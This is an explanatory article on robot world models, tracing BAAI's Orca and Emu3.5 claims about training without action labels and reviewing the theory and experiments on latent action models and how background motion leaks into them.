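# Orca, the BAAI world model whose base was trained without action labels

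## World models, robot actions and why action labels are scarce

A world model predicts how the state of an environment will change. Roboticists want such models so that a robot can work out likely outcomes before it moves. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to cognitive scientists of the 1960s, who proposed that people plan by mental simulation, and to the control theory of the 1970s. It became prominent again in 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation learned by a neural network. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats that result as the start of the current wave of research. Orca, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in July 2026, is a world foundation model, meaning a large world model intended for many tasks. Unusually, BAAI trained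 its base without action labels, the records of which command or movement accompanied each observation.

### Predicting with and without actions

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. The *state* is a description of the environment at one moment, including where the cup stands, how full it is and the angle of each joint in the arm. The robot has only incomplete information about the state, called an *observation*, which here consists of its camera images and joint readings. A camera at table height, for example, cannot see whether there is coffee in the cup. In practice, engineers use images, text or learned features in place of the full state, and the system has to infer the rest from what it saw earlier. An *action* is a command, such as "move the gripper two centimetres left" or "close the fingers". A *policy* chooses actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to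 World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions and the task $g$. A policy that imitates human demonstrations may move the cup successfully without explicitly predicting anything about it.

A world model does make that prediction, and there are two versions of it. Write $s$ for the current state, $s'$ for the next one and $a$ for the action. Without actions, the model estimates

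$$p(s' \mid s),$$

the probability of each next state given the present one. With actions, it estimates

$$p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Ordinary kitchen videos are enough to train the action-free version. The later frames are hidden, the model predicts them, and training adjusts the model according to the error. Training the action-conditioned version also requires a record of what the robot arm did between the frames.

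The two are related by a simple sum:

$$p(s' \mid s) = \sum_a p_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a).$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)$ is how often people took action $a$ in the recordings. An action-free predictor therefore averages over whatever people happened to do, which Zhu gives as the reason for its limited use in planning. Suppose that people lift the cup in 80% of the clips and shove it towards the table's edge in 20%, that a lifted cup never falls, and that a shoved one falls nine times in ten. The action-free model will put the chance of a fall at 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. As a forecast of the next clip, that is exactly right. A robot about to shove the cup needs the figure 0.9, and a robot about to lift it needs the figure 0. Nor can anyone work backwards from 0.18, because clips in which people shoved the cup 90% of the time and it fell once in five would give the same number.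 (Real video does contain hints, since the hand is usually in the frame. Some systems exploit them by inferring latent actions, codes that stand for what changed between two frames.)

A robot can use $p(s' \mid s, a)$ to plan its actions. In the planning loop that Zhu describes, the robot predicts the outcomes of many candidate action sequences, picks the sequence whose outcome is closest to the goal, carries out only its first action, then observes the result and replans. Engineers call this model predictive control.

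Even with action labels, conditioning on recorded actions does not by itself isolate their effects, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*. For example, human operators might slow down whenever a cup is full, while the camera cannot see inside it. Full cups spill more often, so a model that learns from these recordings will associate slow movement with spills, and a robot planning with it would speed up to avoid them. A planner needs $p(s' \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a))$, where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that somebody sets the action deliberately. Estimates of this probability can be wrong when they come from recordings in which the operator chose the action for unseen reasons.

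### Forward models, inverse models and what they predict

A model of $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is a *forward dynamics model*. An *inverse dynamics model* estimates $p(a \mid s, s')$. Given one picture of the cup on the table and another of it five centimetres higher, the inverse model infers a lift. According to Zhu, it can turn a predicted video into commands for the robot, and it can fill in missing action labels for existing video. Both uses have limits. Several actions may lead to the same outcome (the arm can grip the cup or scoop it up from below), and an action-free model may predict a transition that the robot cannot carry out.

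The chain rule of probability ties these pieces together. Leaving out the history and the task for brevity, Zhu's identity is

$$p(s', a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, s').$$

A policy with a forward model describes the same joint distribution as an action-free predictor with an inverse model. This makes action-free training attractive in principle, because $p(s' \mid s)$ needs no labels and can be learned from a very large body of video, while $p(a \mid s, s')$ can be learned from a modest amount of labelled robot data. The equivalence is exact only when both factors describe the same behaviour in the same body. If the video shows human hands and the labels come from a two-fingered gripper, this condition fails, and experiments must establish how far the approach reduces the need for labelled data.

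World models can represent the next state $s'$ in different forms. Some predict pixels, which people can inspect easily, but the model spends a lot of computation on the grain of the table as well as on the cup. Others compress each picture into tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, and predict those much as a language model predicts words. GAIA-1, a driving model, works this way and then decodes the tokens into video, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). A third group predicts learned features, which are lists of numbers that an encoder network computes from the picture. Meta's V-JEPA predicts features of video without ever reconstructing the pixels.

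Predicting features takes less computation and can leave out irrelevant detail, but Zhu warns that the encoder can collapse, giving the same constant output for every picture. The next state is then perfectly predictable, but the features give the robot no useful information, so developers have to add something to the training to prevent this. Even without collapse, an encoder may keep what is easy to predict and drop details the robot needs, such as a thin handle it has to grip. Wang and colleagues argue that the form of the prediction does not determine what a model can do, and that evaluators should test the two separately.

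### Where action labels come from

Most action labels come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a physical robot through a task while a computer records everything the robot senses and does. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) used 250 demonstrations of one task on one robot. Each lasted about a minute and a half to two minutes, for a total of less than seven hours. Thirty times a second, the software stored images from the wrist and head cameras, the joint states of both arms and the speed of the robot's base. The action label came from the joints of a leader arm, which the operator moves by hand and the robot copies. A robot with different joints could not use those labels unchanged.

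Developers of language models never faced this problem. As *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) points out, their text and images were already on the internet, whereas somebody has to set out to collect robot actions. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, itemize the cost: a robot, a control rig, a trained operator for the full duration, a staged scene and continuing maintenance. Even ALOHA, a low-cost platform, comes to about $20,000 per station. Doubling the data means roughly doubling the robots and the staff. Their survey of datasets shows the result:

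| Dataset | Hours | How people collected it |
|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot) | 350 | 50 collectors over 12 months |
| AgiBot World (robot) | 2,976 | a fleet of 100 robots |
| All public robot data, on a generous count | about 20,000 | many laboratories |
| Egocentric-100K (human video) | 100,405 | 14,228 workers wearing camera glasses |
| HumanNet (human video) | 1,000,000 | mostly first-person video from the web |

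DROID and Egocentric-100K both average about seven hours per contributor, but Egocentric-100K could have 14,000 contributors because people needed only a pair of glasses to film themselves. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) compared teleoperation with human video on its own tasks. Teleoperation required two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, while human video produced about 45. People also finish the tasks faster with their own hands, so the gap in completed episodes was wider, at 38 per person-hour for teleoperation and 214 for human video.

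Training on human video can still involve action labels, however. Ma and colleagues estimate the position of the hand in each clip, convert it into the position of an imaginary gripper, and train on these "pseudo-action labels". A model counts as trained without action labels only if it used neither estimated labels like these nor labels from teleoperation.

### Two families of robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that is first pretrained on images and text, then fine-tuned on robot demonstrations until it outputs commands. The term dates from RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. RT-2 wrote robot actions as text tokens, so the same network could answer a question about a picture or move an arm. Later VLAs mostly output a short sequence of future actions at once. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) credit VLAs with good language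 following and knowledge of objects. For example, a VLA may recognize an unusual cup because its image-text data contained one. The weakness of VLAs is that they need many action labels. π0, a well-known VLA, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Kadam and Parsa also report an argument, made by the developers of a rival design, that robot actions are a VLA's only training signal about physics.

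World-action models (WAMs), the rivals to VLAs, are policies that learn to predict future observations as well as actions, usually starting from a video model. In the cup example, a WAM learns to predict both the next frames of the lift and the commands that produce it. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) distinguishes two designs. In joint prediction, the model generates the frames and commands together. In the other design, it predicts the future first and infers the actions from it, as an inverse dynamics model does. WAMs are attractive because they can learn part of the job from video without action labels. According to *Physical AI* (2026), video provides broad predictive training, and robot interaction connects it to actions. Kadam and Parsa list two disadvantages of WAMs, weaker reasoning about language and the heavy computation needed to run large video networks.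 The two families overlap, since some recent VLAs also predict future images or features.

### Does a model without action inputs deserve the name?

Researchers disagree about whether a model of $p(s' \mid s)$ is a world model. Hou and colleagues argue that a world model has to predict how the future changes under actions relevant to the robot, and that generating plausible future video is not enough. Their reason is practical, since a robot that corrects itself as it goes gains little from a realistic video of a cup rising if the video would look the same whichever way the gripper moved. Their view also has a precedent in an early formulation by Schmidhuber, in which, as Zidan and colleagues note, the world model predicts future inputs from pairs of inputs and actions. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers insist on action inputs in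 order to separate world models from ordinary video prediction.

Zhu defends using "world model" broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A weather model need not reproduce every detail of the atmosphere, and a world model may similarly capture how cups fall without capturing what a particular arm can do to them. Zhu adds that this knowledge can later carry over to an action-conditioned model or a policy and may reduce the number of labels it needs. *Back to the Features* (2025) likewise requires only past observations, with an "optional conditioning signal". NVIDIA's definition, which Zhang and colleagues quote as the opposite extreme from action-conditioned definitions, centres on generating video that captures spatial and physical properties.

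Some definitions are stricter than either camp's. The definition from OpenWorldLib, an open-source project, requires perception, interaction and memory, so it excludes text-to-video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, according to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*.

The line is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Hou and colleagues count a language instruction as a high-level action, so a model that predicts what follows "put the cup on the shelf" can meet their definition without a motor command. Their equations also include a "passive world model" that takes no motor commands. Having an action input doesn't prove much either, because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a model can take a command as input and still produce a smooth, realistic video that the command had no effect on. As a better test, they propose giving the model two different actions from the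 same starting point and checking whether its predictions differ in the way the real outcomes do.

Orca's base is a world model in the broad sense because it predicts the next state, regardless of how BAAI trained it. Whether it is one in the narrow sense depends on whether its predictions change with something a robot can do or a person can ask for.

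## What BAAI reported about Orca

BAAI, a non-profit research laboratory, claims that Orca models the next state of the world, that its base was trained without action labels, and that it matches specialized systems on five robotics tasks. This report does not establish Orca's architecture, size, training data or training stages, nor the five tasks, the systems it was compared with, or the scores. The wording of the claims still matters because BAAI had already described an earlier model, Emu3.5, as predicting the next state, and that model had never controlled a robot.

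### What the three claims assert

The next-state claim fits many designs, because models with and without action inputs all predict the next state. "Next" can also mean different lengths of time. When a robot lifts a cup, the next state in a frame-by-frame model comes a thirtieth of a second later, when the gripper has moved a few millimetres. In a model that works in steps of a task, it comes when the cup is on the shelf. Frame-by-frame prediction could help the robot correct its grip, and predicting the finished lift could help it decide what to do afterwards.

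The term "world foundation model" doesn't indicate whether a model was trained on actions. Zidan and colleagues' main example is NVIDIA's Cosmos, which learned from more than 20 million hours of video. But in *GreenWAM*, Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) use the same term for a model they trained on the actions of 20 robot families, converted into shared joint coordinates.

The claim about action labels is more specific, and it is easy to read too much into it. A base model is usually the network as it stands after the first and largest round of training, before developers adapt it to anything. Orca could have a base without action labels and still have learned from thousands of labelled demonstrations afterwards. Researchers at BAAI and other Chinese institutions have built a model in this way before. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, first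 trained their model, UniVLA, to predict the coming frames of robot videos from an instruction and the frames so far, without any actions. Then they put action tokens between the frames and trained the model to predict those. The finished policy averaged 95.5% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, against 85.5% for a version of π0. The video stage alone could not have produced that score, since it gave the model no practice at issuing commands. (Developers can also leave the pretrained model frozen and train a small module on top of it, as in *One from Infinity* (2026), but that module learns from demonstrations too.)

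As worded, the claim supports only the reading that BAAI kept action labels out of Orca's base and used them later, not the stronger reading that Orca controls robots without having had action labels at any stage. If so, it matters how many hours of labelled robot data the later stages took. It also matters whether BAAI counts estimated hand positions as action labels, or language instructions, which UniVLA's developers treat as a general form of action.

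BAAI's claim that Orca matches specialized systems is missing nearly all the details needed to interpret it. A "specialized" system could be a policy for one task, trained on perhaps seven hours of demonstrations, or a vision-language-action model for robot control in general, trained on ten thousand. One copy of Orca might do all five tasks, or BAAI might have fine-tuned a separate copy for each, in which case the result is about five specialists that share a base. The robot may have been physical or simulated. The number of trials also matters, because with ten per task, one failure lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. A "robotics task" could mean moving an arm, planning the steps of a job, or generating images of an arm at work, and BAAI's manipulation test for Emu3.5 consisted of planning and image generation.

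### Emu3.5, an earlier next-state model

BAAI released Emu3.5 in October 2025. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes it as a "multimodal world model that natively predicts the next state across vision and language". Orca is also described as a world model and comes from BAAI, but the evidence in this report does not show that it descends from Emu3.5 or reuses any part of it.

Emu3.5 has the structure of a large language model, with 34.1 billion parameters. Its developers started from the weights of Qwen3, Alibaba's language model, and added 131,072 tokens for pieces of pictures to a vocabulary that also has 151,854 text tokens. A separate network, the tokenizer, turns each picture into a grid of these picture tokens, one for roughly every 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens.

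A single objective covers words and pictures alike. The model reads a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and learns to predict each one from those before it, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

During pretraining, the weight $w_i$ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for picture tokens, which would otherwise dominate. Under this objective, the "next state" is the next picture or stretch of text in the sequence, and the model produces a picture by predicting its tokens one after another.

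Emu3.5 was pretrained on about 13 trillion tokens. A little over half of the training mix came from internet videos, and the rest was mainly captioned images, captioned clips and plain text. The roughly 63 million videos averaged 6.5 minutes each and totaled about 6.8 million hours, more than 300 times the roughly 20,000 hours of public robot data. Software cut each video into scenes, kept only a few still frames and placed the transcribed speech between them. A cooking video might become a picture of a whole onion, the cook's sentence about chopping it, and a picture of the chopped onion.

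On average the software kept 0.27 frames per second, or one every 3.7 seconds. The toilet-cleaning robot described earlier logged thirty actions a second, so it would have carried out about 110 between two frames, and a gripper can close on a cup and lift it in that time. The wide spacing does let the training window cover a long stretch of each procedure. The window's 32,768 tokens hold up to 32 pictures of 1,024 tokens each, or about two minutes of video at the average rate. Emu3.5's training video therefore contained plenty of material on the order of events but very little on the moment of contact. When a user wants continuous video, a second network, which BAAI adapted from Alibaba's Wan 2.2, fills in the motion between the frames.

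Emu3.5's developers list no motor commands among the pretraining data, so its base, too, had no action labels in the usual sense. (A cook who announces that it is time to fold in the egg whites is labelling an action in a looser sense, and the transcripts must contain a great many sentences of that kind.)

### The embodied-manipulation test

After pretraining, the developers fine-tuned Emu3.5 on six groups of tasks, one of which they call embodied manipulation. For this they used about 973,000 samples from robot recordings, 920,000 of them from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection. Instead of training the model on the robots' commands, they divided each recording into subtasks, gave each subtask a short description, and kept the picture at the moment it ended. The model learned to continue the sequence

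$$l_1,\; o_{t_1},\; l_2,\; o_{t_2},\; \dots$$

where $l_i$ is the description of subtask $i$ and $o_{t_i}$ is the picture of its completion. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the task of putting a cup away, such a model would write "open the cupboard", draw the open cupboard, write "pick up the cup", and so on. To process Open X-Embodiment, software looked for frames in which there was a lot of motion or the gripper changed state. If it read the gripper state from the robots' logs, then those logs helped to choose the pictures even though no command entered the sequence.

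Another of the six groups gave Emu3.5 something close to an action input. The developers took 200,000 clips of walking and driving, worked out how the camera had moved, and turned each movement into a written direction. A user can then tell the model where to go and receive the next view. Emu3.5 acquired this ability in fine-tuning, so here again readers can infer little about the finished system from a statement about its base.

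To test manipulation, the developers collected 331 cases with five types of robot and more than 50 tasks, each of 3 to 13 steps. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's general image generator, and ChatGPT acted as the judge. It compared the two outputs on the clarity of the subtasks, progress through the task, agreement between text and pictures, image quality, a consistent background and respect for physical laws. Emu3.5 won 67.1% of the comparisons, tied 2.4% and lost 30.5%, which works out at 222, 8 and 101 cases. (The developers' breakdown into 10 photographs, 109 validation samples and 192 synthesized cases adds up to only 311, but the percentages fit 331.)

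This is reasonable evidence that Emu3.5 makes better illustrated plans than a general image generator, at least as rated by ChatGPT. One of the developers' examples also suggests that Emu3.5 does more than repeat its training data. In the training recordings of T-shirt folding, the collar pointed towards the near side of the table. When a test picture showed the shirt the other way round, the model still located the sleeves and corners and folded it in the planned order.

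However, the test did not involve a robot or any competing model that could control one. In the developers' examples, the starting picture did not establish where the robot's arms were, so Emu3.5 drew them in a plausible place. That is fine for an illustration, but controlling a real arm requires knowing exactly where it is bolted to the table. The developers leave robots that act in the physical world to future work.

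### From a picture to a motor command

A motor command specifies joint angles, speeds or forces, and a picture of a gripper holding a cup gives none of these directly. The picture does not show how hard the fingers press, and distance from the camera is hard to judge from a single view. Something has to convert the predicted pictures into commands, and the pictures have to be accurate enough for those commands to work.

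*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a simulated robot arm could complete a task by following a generated video. Video generators were given a picture of a simulated kitchen and a task. The researchers tracked the gripper and the object through each generated video, estimated depth to place both in three dimensions, and inferred from their relative motion when the gripper should close. The simulated arm then carried out the resulting movements. Over 101 tasks, the best generator, ByteDance's SeedDance 2.0, succeeded 16.5% of the time. Some of the failures came from converting video into movements, since even recordings of actual robot runs in the simulator succeeded only 60.4% of the time after the same conversion. With true depths instead of estimated ones, those recordings succeeded 98.1% of the time. The 16.5% figure therefore understates how often the generated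 videos showed usable movements, but it is still far below the 60.4% for recordings.

The same experiment bears on Emu3.5's use of an AI judge. Two vision-language models rated the physical plausibility of every video, and so did four people. These are the results for the seven general-purpose generators, without robot-specific training:

| Generator | Plausibility, AI judges | Plausibility, human raters (1–5) | Tasks completed |
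|---|---|---|---|
| SeedDance 2.0 | 2.13 | 3.77 | 16.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | 2.14 | 3.42 | 14.6% |
| Wan 2.7 | 2.12 | 3.60 | 13.6% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 2.04 | 2.23 | 11.2% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1.89 | 2.69 | 6.9% |
| Wan 2.2 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 4.4% |
| LTX 2.3 | 2.39 | 1.46 | 3.9% |

The AI judges gave their highest score to LTX 2.3, which completed the fewest tasks. Across all eleven models and variants in the experiment, their ratings had almost no correlation with success (−0.03). Human ratings of plausibility for the same eleven entries correlated with success at about 0.64, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' claim that the human ratings confirm the pattern. The experiment had only eleven entries and did not include ChatGPT as a judge, but its AI ratings were a poorer guide to success than its human ratings. An AI's preference is the only score that BAAI gives for Emu3.5's manipulation.

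*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) shows how a convincing video can fail when a robot repeats its motion. In a video from Wan 2.6, the fingers touch an object without gripping it, yet the object rises. When a simulated robot repeats the motion, the object stays where it is. The benchmark's developers converted robot videos into commands using an inverse dynamics model trained on action-labelled recordings. For videos of successful runs, the recovered commands worked 95.7% of the time if the training had included a large amount of simulated data, and 71.4% if it had included only 50 real demonstrations per task. Conversion does not always require action labels. For videos of human hands, the developers tracked the fingers and mapped them geometrically onto a gripper, which worked 97.1% of the time. If Orca's five tasks involved moving a robot, some component had to turn its predictions or internal features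 into commands, and the strong reading of BAAI's claim holds only if that component also used no action labels.

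## What theory says can be learned from video without actions

Latent actions, the codes for what changed between two frames, can stand in for missing action labels. A *latent action model* infers them with an inverse model and a forward model, which developers train together on pairs of consecutive frames, $o$ and $o'$. The inverse model computes the code $z$ from both frames, and the forward model rebuilds the second frame from the first frame and $z$:

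$$z = f(o, o'), \qquad \hat{o}' = g(o, z).$$

Training adjusts both networks to minimize the squared error between the rebuilt frame and the real one,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o' - g(o, f(o, o')) \rVert^2.$$

The forward model never receives $o'$, so anything new in the second frame has to reach it through $z$. Lachapelle (2025) points out in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* that, without a limit, $z$ could be a copy of $o'$. The error would then be zero, but $z$ would be useless as an action. Developers therefore keep $z$ small, as a short list of numbers or one entry from a fixed set of codes. They hope that if only the robot arm moves, the most compact description of the change is what the arm did.

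The usual recipe comes from LAPO, which Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang introduced in 2023. Once the two networks are trained, the inverse model assigns a $z$ to every pair of frames in the unlabelled video. A policy then learns to predict $z$ from the current frame alone. Finally, a small set of action-labelled recordings trains a decoder that turns $z$ into commands. (BAAI's claims do not establish whether Orca uses latent actions.)

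### When the codes match the actions

Lachapelle proves that, under some conditions, a version of the LAPO objective gives every action its own code, and that the code means the same thing in every situation. The proof assumes a finite list of actions and at least as many codes. The current frame and the action must fully determine the next frame, and two different actions must never have the same result. The data must also meet certain conditions. For example, for any two actions, there must be some situations in which people take either one.

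Even then, somebody has to work out which action each code stands for, for example that code 3 always means "left". LAPO uses the labelled recordings to do this.

The data condition matters because demonstrators can be too predictable. If everyone who sees the cup lifts it in the same way, the forward model can predict the next frame without $z$, and the inverse model can output the same code every time without making the prediction worse. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, find a milder form of this problem in a simplified model with linear networks, where $z$ contained less information about the demonstrators' actions when those actions were more predictable. They recommend more varied, exploratory recordings, which experts may not provide.

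Real video also breaks the assumption that the frame and the action determine what comes next. Curtains blow, people walk past and cameras shake. Researchers use the term *exogenous noise* for changes that the agent's actions do not cause.

### Why the code may record the background

Suppose each frame consists of just two numbers, the position of a gripper and the position of a curtain behind it. Between frames, the action moves the gripper by an amount $q$ with variance 1. The wind moves the curtain by an independent amount $\varepsilon$ with variance 4. Both average zero, and $z$ can hold only one number. The forward model already has the old positions, so its error depends on what $z$ leaves out:

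| What $z$ stores | Error for the gripper | Error for the curtain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gripper's movement, $q$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| the sum, $q + \varepsilon$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| the curtain's movement, $\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No other mixture gives a better reconstruction than storing the curtain alone. The best "latent action" for reconstruction therefore contains no information about the real action, so no decoder could recover the action from it, however many labels it was trained on.

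Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for linear networks, where training a latent action model amounts to principal component analysis. This standard method keeps the directions in which data vary most, whatever causes the variation. In their simulation, each observation had 128 numbers and each action had 8. $z$ captured the action first when the movements of other agents had a quarter of the variance of the action's effects, but captured those movements first when they had four times the variance, as in the curtain example. Moderate random noise spread evenly over all 128 numbers did little harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction.

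A larger $z$ only partly solves the problem. With room for two numbers, $z$ would store both the gripper and the curtain, and a decoder could learn to ignore the curtain. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) enlarged $z$ from 128 numbers to 8,192. A simple linear readout then recovered the true actions about 2.5 times as accurately. But control stayed poor, and Nikulin and colleagues think this is probably because the policy had to predict all of $z$, including whatever it stored about the background.

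### How the next background leaks into the code

Zhang and colleagues add background change to the frame as a separate term. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, model where it comes from. They split the state into a controllable part $s$, which the agent's actions affect (the arm and the cup), and an exogenous part $\xi$, which changes by itself (the curtain, the light, passers-by). The frame depends on both, $o = h(s, \xi)$, and the change from one frame to the next has two components:

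$$o' - o = \underbrace{h(s', \xi) - h(s, \xi)}_{\text{the action's effect}} + \underbrace{h(s', \xi') - h(s', \xi)}_{\text{exogenous change}}.$$

The first component is the change that would have occurred if the arm had moved and the background had stayed still. The second is the change in the background with the arm already in its new position.

Lee and colleagues then prove that, in the linear model, a code that minimizes the reconstruction error always contains some information about the next background, $\xi'$, an effect called *future leakage*. The forward model has only $o$ and $z$ as inputs, and the new background appears only in $o'$. If $z$ contained nothing about it, the forward model could at best predict an average background, and the squared error would include all the variation around that average. Encoding some of that variation in $z$ lowers the error, so the best code must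 include some of it. When they made the background change more often in a simulation, $z$ became more dependent on the background and less informative about the action.

The proof assumes linear networks, a background that evolves independently of the arm, and a demonstrator whose choices ignore the background. A cook who steps aside for somebody crossing the kitchen violates the last of these. The proof also assumes that, against a given background, an action changes the frame by the same amount wherever the arm starts, which is untrue of pixels. The theorem shows that some of the background leaks, but not that enough leaks to spoil a robot's control.

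To check whether leakage occurs in practice, Lee and colleagues tested the model that infers latent actions in LAPA, a system for pretraining robot policies on video. They used real robot recordings from the Bridge V2 dataset, along with altered copies in which a different, simulated robot makes the same movements. The robot's appearance is the exogenous state in this test. They gave the inverse model an original first frame and an altered second frame, then gave the forward model the resulting $z$ and the original first frame. The output resembled the altered frame, whereas it would have shown the original robot in its new position if $z$ had held only the movement.

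They measured similarity in decibels, where a 10-decibel drop means ten times the squared error. Compared with ordinary reconstruction, the swap made the output 7.3 decibels worse as a prediction of the true next frame, or about five times the squared error. As a prediction of the altered frame, the output was only 1.9 decibels worse than LAPA's output when both input frames were altered. LAPA was 1.4 decibels worse on fully altered pairs than on original ones, so the strangeness of the altered images explains little of the 7.3-decibel drop. The output after the swap was therefore about 4 decibels closer to the altered frame than to the true one.

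This is good evidence that LAPA's codes can carry appearance as well as movement. It is weaker evidence about how much appearance they carry in ordinary video, where the robot stays the same from one frame to the next. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) give a similar caution about their own test, in which they spliced unrelated videos together. A model can predict the frame after a cut well only by putting all of that frame into $z$. Their models could not do this, and the prediction error at least doubled at the cuts with each of the three methods they used to restrict $z$. When they turned the predictions back into pictures, a little of the new scene appeared, in very poor quality, and more of it appeared when $z$ had more capacity.

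The two results are compatible, because a code can be large enough to store a robot's colouring and still be far too small to store a whole new scene. The models also differ. LAPA's predicts pixels, while Garrido and colleagues' models predict features from a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and were trained on a large, varied collection of YouTube videos. Garrido and colleagues suspect that this variety makes copying harder to learn. A low reconstruction error does not show that a latent action is useful for control. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* proposes checking instead whether the code predicts controllable effects, stays stable when the background or camera changes, and maps simply onto real commands.

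### Better visual features

In the curtain example, what the code stores depends on how strongly the curtain's movement shows up in the data. If an encoder shrank that movement to a third of its size, the movement's variance would fall from 4 to about 0.44, and the best one-number code would store the gripper's movement instead. Lee and colleagues express the same idea in a formula, in which the average exogenous change equals how often the background changes multiplied by how strongly the features respond when it does. Developers who use existing video have little control over how often the background changes, but they can choose the encoder.

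Lee and colleagues compared several remedies on Bridge V2. One replaced raw pixels with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. Another used pairs of videos with the same movement but different exogenous states. The inverse model computes $z$ from one video and the forward model has to rebuild the other, so $z$ helps only by encoding what the two videos share. A third also required the model to predict the true action from $z$. In the table, an error of 1 is as bad as always guessing the average movement.

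| Training | Error in recovering the gripper's movement | Result of the frame swap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reconstruction | 0.42 | 0.69 dB closer to the altered frame |
| Paired videos | 0.36 | 3.18 dB closer to the true frame |
| DINOv2 features | 0.32 | 3.36 dB closer to the true frame |
| Predicting the true action | 0.12 | 3.95 dB closer to the true frame |

All three remedies reversed the result of the frame swap, but only action labels brought the error close to zero. Reducing leakage evidently does not guarantee that the action takes its place in the code. (Other researchers have tried to suppress leakage directly. *CLAW* (2026) does so with adversarial training and no labels, and its developers report the best overall performance among the latent action methods they compared.)

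The background also affects models that predict learned features. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, using the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated figures run or hop in front of natural video. They froze either the figure's motion or the background's and measured how much $z$ changed. Freezing the background accounted for 76% of the combined change in LAPO, which predicts pixels, and 40% in LAOM, Nikulin and colleagues' improved version of LAPO, which predicts learned features.

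Xie and colleagues reduced this to 9% without any action labels. Their model compresses each frame into a short description and then has to pick out the matching frame from others taken moments earlier or later. The figure's pose helps it do this, since scenery that looks the same in all of these frames can't distinguish them. Compression alone was not enough. On one figure, the error in recovering actions was 1.14 with the full method and 3.32 without the matching task, worse than LAOM's 2.70.

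### Segmentation

Another remedy is to mark which pixels belong to the agent. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) does this with SAM 2.1, a general segmentation model that can follow the agent through a video when given a box around the agent in the first frame. The paper's method, MaskLAM, counts reconstruction error only on the agent's pixels, so recording the curtain no longer lowers the error.

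In the Distracting Control Suite, policies built on LAPO's codes achieved 8% of the expert's score, and those built on MaskLAM's achieved 36%. A version of LAOM with 128,000 action labels reached 57%. On robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, MaskLAM reached 83% of the expert's success rate, compared with 78% for LAOM with labels and 64% for LAPO. Fechner and colleagues' headline figures are up to 3.51 times less error in recovering actions and 4.97 times higher scores than LAPO. Those results used perfect masks from the simulator, though SAM's masks did almost as well.

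Masks helped less on real robot video. Xie and colleagues added them to a latent action model called UniVLA (a different system from the UniVLA described earlier) and tested it on six datasets. UniVLA computes a continuous code and then rounds it to the nearest entry in a fixed list. Masks slightly reduced the error of the continuous codes on five datasets, but they reduced the error of the rounded codes, which UniVLA's policy uses, on only one. Masks also leave the agent's own appearance in the picture.

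A mask that covers only the arm creates another problem for anyone who wants a world model and not just a policy. Training then ignores errors in predicting the cup, so the forward model may not learn what happens to it.

### A few action labels

Nikulin and colleagues obtained the best-known result on labels. They collected 5,000 recordings for each of four simulated figures, with moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. They scored policies on a scale where 1 is the performance of a policy trained by imitation on all the true actions. The usual recipe uses the few labels only to train the final decoder. Nikulin and colleagues also used them earlier, by training $z$ to predict the true action wherever a label existed. With labels for 2.5% of the data, this made the policies 4.2 times as good on average and brought the score to 0.44. Both versions had the same labels, so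 the gain came from using them while $z$ was being learned.

The theory fits this result. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, labels for 1% of the data were enough to make $z$ capture the action even when the noise had four times the action's variance. According to Lee and colleagues, labels help because the true action is the same whatever the background looks like, so a code that predicts it accurately cannot vary much with the background, at least in the components used for the prediction. Other components can vary freely, which may be why, in Xie and colleagues' measurements, 128,000 labels made LAOM's codes much better at revealing the action but reduced the background's share of the response only from 40% to 25%.

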